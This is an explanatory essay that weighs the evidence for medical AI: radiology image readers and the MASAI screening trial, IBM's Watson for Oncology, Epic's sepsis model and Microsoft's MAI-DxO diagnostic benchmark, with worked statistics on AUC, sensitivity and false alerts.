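Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. Most imaging programs give each patient a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged. Suppose a program gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients with pneumonia, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three patients without it. With a threshold of 0.7, the program flags one of the two ill patients and none of the healthy ones, so its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 100%. With a threshold of 0.35, it flags both ill patients and one healthy one, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 67%.

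The area under the curve (AUC) measures a program's performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has six such pairs, and the ill patient scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program scores 1. A program with a high AUC can still miss many ill patients if the hospital sets the threshold too high.

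### CheXNet and the shortcut problem

In November 2017, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues said in *CheXNet* that their neural network could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They had trained it on a public collection of more than 100,000 images. Andrew Ng, one of the team's leaders, announced the result in a post in which he asked whether radiologists should worry about their jobs.

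The test used 420 X-rays, which four radiologists also read. It measured performance by the F1 score, which counts missed cases and false alarms equally:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low because the researchers had no independent record of who had pneumonia. They used the radiologists' own readings as the standard, and the radiologists often disagreed. The radiologists also read a single frontal image without the patient's history, so their scores are a weak guide to how radiologists perform in a hospital.

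Other objections concerned the labels in the training data, which software had extracted from written reports. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner examined the images in December 2017 and found many that did not match their labels. Many patients labelled as having a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, so a network could classify their images correctly by detecting the drain. This criticism applies only partly to the pneumonia comparison, because radiologists had labelled its test images afresh, but it applies fully to CheXNet's results for the other 13 conditions, which were tested against the extracted labels.

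The chest drain is an example of a shortcut, something that accompanies a disease in the data without being a sign of it. The hospital an X-ray comes from can also be a shortcut, as Zech and colleagues showed in 2018. They used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. A neural network identified an image's source more than 99.9% of the time, using clues such as the markers that technicians place in the corner. Sorting the images by source alone would have given an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia. A network trained on both collections reached 0.93 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.82 on images from a third.

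Many such failures appeared during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2021 Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that described programs for detecting the disease or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans, and found none of the programs fit for clinical use. Several teams had taken their examples of ordinary pneumonia from a collection of X-rays of young children, while their Covid-19 patients were adults. A program could do well on that data by telling children from adults.

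Newer models that combine images with text can also use the wording of a question as a shortcut instead of relying on the image, as *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* found that GPT-5.1 did not do significantly better on Japan's specialist radiology examination with the images than without them. Gemini 3 Pro did use the images, and it reached the standard expected of specialists. Two years earlier, a version of GPT-4 had scored 45%.

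### A trial with 106,000 women

A randomised trial can show whether a program helps even if nobody knows which features it relies on. The largest such trial in cancer screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, whose full results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, a program first estimated the risk, then sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

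| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

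ecancer's press text, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), goes further and presents the 12% reduction as established. Its title is based on counts such as 43 interval cancers of aggressive types with AI and 59 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but how much it benefits patients is uncertain. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer turned up in the next two years. The other 65 may be cancers that would have appeared later, in which case finding them early could save lives. Some may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, considers a real benefit more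 likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle this.

An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found that radiologists had 44% fewer mammogram readings to do with AI. False alarms stayed at about 15 per 1,000 women, compared with six cancers found per 1,000, so most women called back for more tests still did not have cancer.

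The trial took place in one country with one AI program, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist read each mammogram. MASAI is therefore strong evidence that a radiologist with AI can do the work of two, but it provides little evidence about Hinton's prediction that AI would do better by itself.

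*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's program on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The program's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Both figures are low partly because the study followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the screening. The program's specificity was slightly lower than the radiologists', at 94.3% against 95.2%. When the researchers then ran the program on current patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect their care, the new data differed enough from the old data that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram.

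### Programs that look for many conditions

Most imaging programs check for one condition, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. In September 2026, Alibaba's research institute and a hospital in Hangzhou published a program in *Science* that checks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the abdomen. *RADAR*, the paper describing it, reports training on more than 400,000 CT scans and doctors' reports on them, with no further hand labelling. The program separates the organs in each scan and matches each organ with the sentences about it in the report. To check a new scan, it compares each organ with descriptions of the finding as present and as absent.

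RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on 39,160 examinations at the hospital and about 0.895 at eight outside centres, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). The drop is small compared with the one Zech and colleagues found. The developers also gave scans of 300 patients to 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, and RADAR did better on average than 23 of them. The three who beat it were all senior.

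Tests of this kind may underrate radiologists, who normally know the patient's symptoms and history. For example, *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of breast screening in which AI had a higher AUC than radiologists reading a set of test cases (0.87 against 0.81). AI was only about as good as the decisions radiologists had made in actual screening.

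General-purpose AI models such as GPT-5 and Gemini have improved quickly on hard cases. In September 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues introduced *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a test in which the reader must diagnose from the image alone. Four radiologists averaged 83% on its 50 cases, four trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. That November, the same laboratory reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the new model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning.

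The 2026 version has 200 cases and scores confidence as well as accuracy. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. A model can be that accurate and still score much lower because confident errors lose points. With up to 10 points per case, a model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong scores 400, but it would score 1,200 if it answered "I don't know" on those 80.

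The ranking of models also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), GPT-5 scored 31% on 679 radiology cases and Gemini 3 Pro scored 22%. Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably underestimate what AI can do now.

### Why there is still a shortage of radiologists

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job advertisements for radiologists, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. Official projections put job growth in radiology at 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according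 to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

A common explanation is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Gans cites the writer Deena Mousa's finding that diagnosis takes about a third of radiologists' time. They spend the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and similar work. Herpfer argues that when AI takes over one task, doctors spend more time on the others.

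Demand has also risen. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and partly because AI has made scans quicker and cheaper.

These two explanations are not enough, even together. Suppose a hospital system has 100 radiologists who spend a third of their time on diagnosis, and AI takes over all of it. About 67 radiologists could then do the remaining work. If that work grows by 25%, the system needs about 84, which still leaves 16 too many. Real hospitals have too few, so radiologists must still be doing most of the reading.

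Until recently, limited coverage was a good explanation for that. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,041 AI devices for radiology, but most such programs answer a single question about a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. RADAR weakens this explanation for abdominal scans, but it came out far too late to have affected the figures on jobs.

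Legal and financial constraints could also keep radiologists in work even if AI read every scan better, so employment figures are not evidence of which reads better. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Liability insurers are wary of automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many patients. Developers also need fresh approval when they retrain a model. But *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study from Germany, reports that screening programmes outside the United States are short of radiologists, which American payment rules do not explain.

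A doctor who trusted the program could also satisfy such rules by quickly approving its readings, which would be risky. Knowable Magazine cites a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when AI gave them wrong suggestions. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Hangzhou hospital, worries that junior doctors who write expert-level reports with RADAR will drop back to a junior level without it. Xiao wants them to read each scan before consulting the program, which improves safety but saves less time.

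### Was Hinton early or wrong?

Within ten years of Hinton's prediction, programs had matched or beaten most radiologists at several kinds of reading, including the 146 abdominal findings, so his defenders can argue that he was early rather than wrong. Knowable Magazine goes further, saying he was right about performance and wrong only about what would happen to jobs. But the prediction did not come true within five years, and radiologists still did better on the hardest mixed cases in 2026, though only slightly on accuracy.

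Allowing Hinton another 10 or 15 years does not justify his recommendation to stop training radiologists. At the 2025 rate of intake, a five-year halt would have removed about 6,000 radiologists from a country that already has too few. Hospitals could not have replaced them quickly, since an American needs ten or eleven years after college to become a specialist radiologist. Because the effects of a halt are so slow, the recommendation depended on correct timing, and anyone who allows Hinton the extra years accepts that his timing was wrong.

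Some of the sceptics' claims have also held up poorly. In 2025 Gans wrote that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for. By November of that year, Gemini 3 Pro did this better than trainee radiologists, at least on the 50 cases in the RadLE benchmark.

### The four checks

For AI that reads medical images, the position in December 2026 is:

1. Reproduced by outsiders: partly passed. Studies without random assignment also found more cancers when radiologists used AI, but MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results when AuntMinnieEurope covered it in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. RADAR's code is public but only a few months old.
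2. Holds on new cases: partly passed. RADAR lost little accuracy at eight outside centres, while Google's mammography program needed a new threshold. Not passed for the Covid-19 programs that Roberts and colleagues reviewed.
3. Used by specialists: passed for assistance. Radiologists use AI to decide which scans are urgent, to improve images and to help summarise reports. Not passed for reading without a radiologist.
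4. Promised effect seen: partly passed for Hinton's prediction, since AI now reads some kinds of image better than most radiologists but did not lead on the hardest mixed cases. Failed for the recommendation, because hospitals needed the radiologists who trained after 2016. MASAI's gains in detection and workload are real, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce deaths.

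## Treatment advice and hospital alerts: Watson for Oncology and the Epic sepsis model

Treatment advice is harder to check than a reading of a scan. Later tests can usually show whether a radiologist was right, but nobody sees how a patient would have fared on a different treatment. IBM began selling treatment advice in about 2014 as Watson for Oncology. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies many American hospitals with their electronic health records, released a program that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of hospitals were soon using each product, although there was very little independent evidence that patients benefited.

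### How IBM built Watson for Oncology

In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where every question has a known answer. IBM then took the Watson name into medicine. A cancer doctor who had joined the company wrote on IBM's blog that Watson's inroads in cancer were "without equal". A sales representative said the system could identify "even new approaches" to treatment, according to a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, which Scientific American republished.

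One of IBM's first partners was MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson adviser before shelving the project. Lynda Chin, who led it, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations and mistakes, was much harder than anyone had thought. There was also too little data, since even 10,000 lung cancer patients are not many for finding small groups who respond differently. An audit also found breaches of purchasing rules, so the failure was not purely technical.

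IBM developed Watson for Oncology separately, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A user entered a patient's details, and the program listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended) and attached articles from medical journals. A couple of dozen doctors at Sloan Kettering decided what Watson should recommend, though many users assumed the advice came from the journals or from patient records around the world.

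STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers prepare Watson for bladder cancer. The doctors had to choose a treatment for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, though one of them pointed out that they had no good evidence for marking any option green. The team would later add cases from the hospital's own patients. These cases taught Watson which treatments the doctors preferred, but did not include whether the patients had lived longer.

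This was a reasonable way to make a leading hospital's opinion available elsewhere. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that its experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. But a program built like this cannot discover new approaches, and it goes out of date unless people keep updating it. Mark Kris, another trainer, said that one conference presentation had changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week, while Watson still had to be given new articles and cases. After nearly six years, Watson covered seven types of cancer.

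In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous summer. Healthcare Dive says the slides contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", and quotes a doctor at a Florida hospital who had told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases." *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reports that the trainers had used hypothetical cases, although IBM had claimed to use real patients. An invented case can teach a rule, but it will probably lack the second illness or missing test result that makes a real patient difficult. STAT found no patient who had been harmed.

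IBM replied that the report was inaccurate and out of date. It said 230 hospitals used its "oncology and genomics offerings", which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Those figures cover several products and count patients whose doctors consulted IBM's software, regardless of the quality of its advice.

### What agreement with doctors can show

Most research on Watson for Oncology consisted of concordance studies, in which researchers entered the details of past patients and counted how often Watson's recommendations included the treatment that local doctors had chosen.

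The best-known study came from Manipal Hospitals in India, where doctors compared Watson's advice with that of their tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss cases together. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that the two agreed on 90% of 638 breast cancer cases, but it also gives rates of 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. Those two rates cannot average 90%, so the figures must use different definitions of agreement. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gives a later figure from India of 93%, recorded after the doctors had been able to revise their original decisions.

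Other hospitals got very different results. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found agreement in 121 of 165 advanced cases, or 73%, at a lung cancer centre in Beijing. A hospital in Copenhagen found about 33% agreement and dropped the project. Across the 26 studies of Watson in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.8%. Low agreement did not always mean bad advice. In South Korea, for example, national insurance did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

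High agreement does not show that advice is useful either. If Watson agrees with the doctors about 90 of 100 patients, those 90 would have had the same treatment without it. Any benefit must come from the other 10, and a concordance study does not show whether Watson or the doctors were right about them. The doctors and Watson may also agree on a treatment that is worse than an alternative. Andrew Norden of IBM told Fierce Biotech that the Indian study was not designed to show whether the machine or the doctors were right, but he still took the 90% as proof that the system was useful.

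Norden's conclusion makes most sense for hospitals without cancer specialists. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had none, and its doctors followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time. A copy of Sloan Kettering's opinion could well be better than the judgement of a generalist with little training in cancer. However, the high rate of agreement shows only that the doctors followed the advice, and as of 2017 IBM had published no study of Watson's effect on patients anywhere.

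### A blind comparison in Bangkok

In a better test, experts judge both treatments without knowing which is Watson's. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test, funded by IBM, at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. The researchers paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments patients had received in 2017 and 2018. The treatments were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs, and a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists rated the rest.

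| Panel's judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both treatments acceptable (including identical ones) | 219 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctors' unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The panel found at least one treatment unacceptable in 94 pairs (30%). It rejected Watson's in 75 (24%) and the doctors' in 47 (15%). In the 66 pairs where it rejected only one treatment, a doctor who always switched to Watson's choice would have corrected 19 decisions and made 47 acceptable ones unacceptable. A doctor who could tell Watson's good suggestions from its bad ones would still have benefited from the 19 corrections.

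The study's design had biases in both directions. Treatments counted as acceptable if they were consistent with the hospital's own practice, which favoured its doctors. But Suwanvecho and colleagues included only patients for whom Watson had offered a treatment available in Thailand, which removed one of Watson's most common problems abroad. By the time the panel met in 2019, some of both Watson's and the doctors' treatments were out of date.

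Suwanvecho and colleagues also cite a breast cancer study in which doctors changed 5% of their decisions after consulting Watson and followed guidelines more closely. This comes closer to measuring benefit, but it does not show that any patients lived longer.

IBM later discontinued Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Companies sell businesses for many reasons, so the sale is weaker evidence about the product than the lack of any trial that measured survival.

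### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic's model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from the electronic record. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic developed the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

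Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when University of Michigan researchers published a large independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

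Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, give the model's sensitivity in that study as 33% (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) and its specificity as 83% (the share of other stays it left alone). In 1,000 stays, 70 would involve sepsis and 930 would not, so

cases caught = 0.33 × 70 ≈ 23

cases missed = 70 − 23 = 47

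false alerts = (1 − 0.83) × 930 ≈ 158

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in eight is correct. The model's specificity is 83%, but there are so many more patients without sepsis that false alerts for 17% of them far outnumber the true alerts. Overall accuracy would also mislead, because the model is right about 795 of the 1,000 stays, while a program that never raised an alert would be right about 930.

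Doctors had already started treating most of the sepsis patients the model flagged. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, about 5 per 1,000 hospital stays. The hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each of those 183.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that Wong, Otles and colleagues had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model first. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic had a better point about the 183 patients, whom clinicians might otherwise have overlooked. A hospital could reasonably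 accept many false alerts to find them.

Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise, though the team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under that definition (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with 4% lower mortality from sepsis (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). The lower mortality may have had other causes, such as better sepsis care in general.

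Later tests mostly supported the critics. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer. The AUC at those hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues combined three studies, covering more than 900,000 patients, and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests have ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. In a clear case of distribution shift, sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals jumped when Covid-19 arrived, even though there were fewer patients, Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

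Another problem was timing. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and a doctor who orders them may already suspect sepsis. This resembles data leakage, except that the clue comes from the doctors' own decisions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the model looked accurate when researchers counted predictions made after tests and treatment had begun, but did no better than chance on data from before that point.

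But a model can predict poorly and still help. The best evidence for Epic's original model is a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, with no increase in the overuse of antibiotics or fluids. An alert can speed up treatment even when the doctor already suspects sepsis, and a test of prediction alone would not measure that benefit. The trial is evidence against dismissing the alerts as useless, but it cannot show that they helped in hundreds of other emergency departments.

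### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, which broadly confirms Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. It beat the original at every site, and its AUC fell only slightly when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

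Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a useful warning in about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70). Staff may have needed less help, though, with patients who were visibly ill on arrival.

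Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study whether the new alerts save lives. TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, has better evidence of saving lives than either version of Epic's model. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that thousands of staff used TREWS over two years and that it allowed treatment to begin nearly two hours sooner. The developers rightly measured what happened to patients, but the figure of nearly 20% comes from comparing patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert waited longer. The quick responses were not assigned at random, and staff may respond faster to some kinds of patient or on quieter days, so the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests.

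### Why hundreds of hospitals were not evidence

The number of hospitals using a product is weak evidence that it works, because hospitals do not reliably test such products and drop the ones that fail. The Florida doctor who complained to IBM about Watson said that the hospital had bought it "for marketing". Regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require a trial before IBM sold it. Epic already ran the records of the hospitals that used its sepsis model, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients. In August 2025, 731 hospitals used the revised model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the original, three years after Epic had released a better one.

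Everyday use did not expose the faults quickly either. A cancer doctor may wait years to learn how a patient did, and never learns how another treatment would have worked. A nurse on a ward sees the false alerts but cannot easily count the sepsis cases that triggered no alert. Forecasters at ECMWF, by contrast, could score GraphCast against the weather every day. Hospitals could have gone on using Watson or the sepsis model for years whether or not it helped, so the number of hospitals using either one is little evidence of whether it did.

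### The four checks

For Watson for Oncology, the position in December 2026 is:

1. Reproduced by outsiders: not passed. The high agreement reported from India did not carry over to many other hospitals.
2. Holds on new cases: partly passed for matching specialists' choices, in countries with similar guidelines and drugs. Not passed for giving advice as good as theirs, since the panel in Bangkok rejected more of Watson's treatments than of the doctors'.
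3. Used by specialists: not passed. IBM has discontinued the product, and some hospitals had given it only a background role.
4. Promised effect seen: not passed. Watson did not find new approaches to treatment, and no trial showed that its advice helped patients to live longer.

For the Epic sepsis model:

1. Reproduced by outsiders: failed for the original model, whose AUC in independent studies was well below Epic's figures. Passed for the revised model.
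2. Holds on new cases: failed for the original at most hospitals that tested it. Partly passed for the revised model, which ranks patients well but still raises mostly false alerts.
3. Used by specialists: partly passed. The alerts run every day in hundreds of hospitals, but that does not show how often doctors and nurses act on them.
4. Promised effect seen: partly passed for the original, on the strength of the MetroHealth trial. Not passed for the revised model, whose effect on deaths remains unmeasured.

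## Diagnosis by language models: the "medical superintelligence" claim of 2025

IBM and Epic sold their medical programs before anyone had good evidence that patients benefited. Microsoft more cautiously described the diagnostic program it announced on 30 June 2025 as a research demonstration without approval for clinical use, but it titled the announcement *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. In it, King and Nori (2025) reported that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had solved up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while experienced doctors had solved 20%. They did not define "superintelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than any person.

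MAI-DxO runs on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such models have since beaten doctors on the records of real emergency patients and in consultations with actors playing patients. But in a large randomised trial, patients did about equally well whether or not their clinician had help from a language model.

### How Microsoft built the test

*The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes detailed accounts of patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 of these cases into an interactive test. Earlier tests usually presented the whole case at once. In Microsoft's test, a doctor or program starts with only two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics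 have not helped. The doctor or program can then ask questions, order specific medical tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case but reveals a finding only when asked for it. If someone orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a result consistent with the rest of the case, because "not available" would hint that the real doctors had investigated the case differently. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model graded the final diagnoses, and its grades differed from physicians' in five of 112 cases. Test prices came mostly from an American health system's list, and each round of questions counted as a $300 visit.

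MAI-DxO has an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to tests that are poor value for money, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered brain scans and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a targeted test, and made the correct diagnosis for $795.

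| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

King and Nori announced that MAI-DxO was more accurate and cheaper than the doctors. That is true of the budget version, but the version that scored 85.5% spent more than twice as much as the doctors did. Most of the accuracy lead over the doctors came from o3, which scored 78.6% without any panel. MAI-DxO's main contribution was to reach about the same accuracy as o3 for less than a third of the cost.

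### The doctors Microsoft chose for comparison

The 21 doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, had a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online references, because the cases were published online and a search could have turned up the answers. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best of them solved 41% of the cases.

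King and Nori acknowledged that doctors normally have colleagues and textbooks, and said they had removed these to make a fair comparison with "raw human performance". This is a fair test of how much one generalist can work out unaided, but a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a specialist. Doctors had eventually diagnosed all 304 cases, which provided the answers used for marking, but they had specialists, laboratories and far more than 12 minutes. Nori and colleagues also ask whether the proper comparison is with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team.

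The doctors' score also depends heavily on the format. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates eight studies that compared AI with doctors. One of them, by McDuff and colleagues at Google, used 302 cases from the same journal series and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere in a list of ten. Doctors scored 44.4% and an older Google model scored 59.1%. That gap is about 15 points, compared with 66 points in Microsoft's study.

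Microsoft's cases also included no patients who were healthy or had a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A program that suspected a rare disease behind every headache might do very well on these cases, but in a family practice it would send hundreds of people for needless scans. King and Nori said that MAI-DxO still needed testing on common illnesses.

### Emergency records and patient actors

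Better evidence came in April 2026 from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked on both this study and MAI-DxO, but most of the team came from universities and hospitals. The study used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors listed the likely diagnoses at three stages, using only what the record contained at that point. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

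| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead over the doctors was largest at triage, when the least information was available. It was right about 51 of the 76 patients, while the two doctors were right about 42 and 38. By admission, o1 was only two patients ahead of the better doctor.

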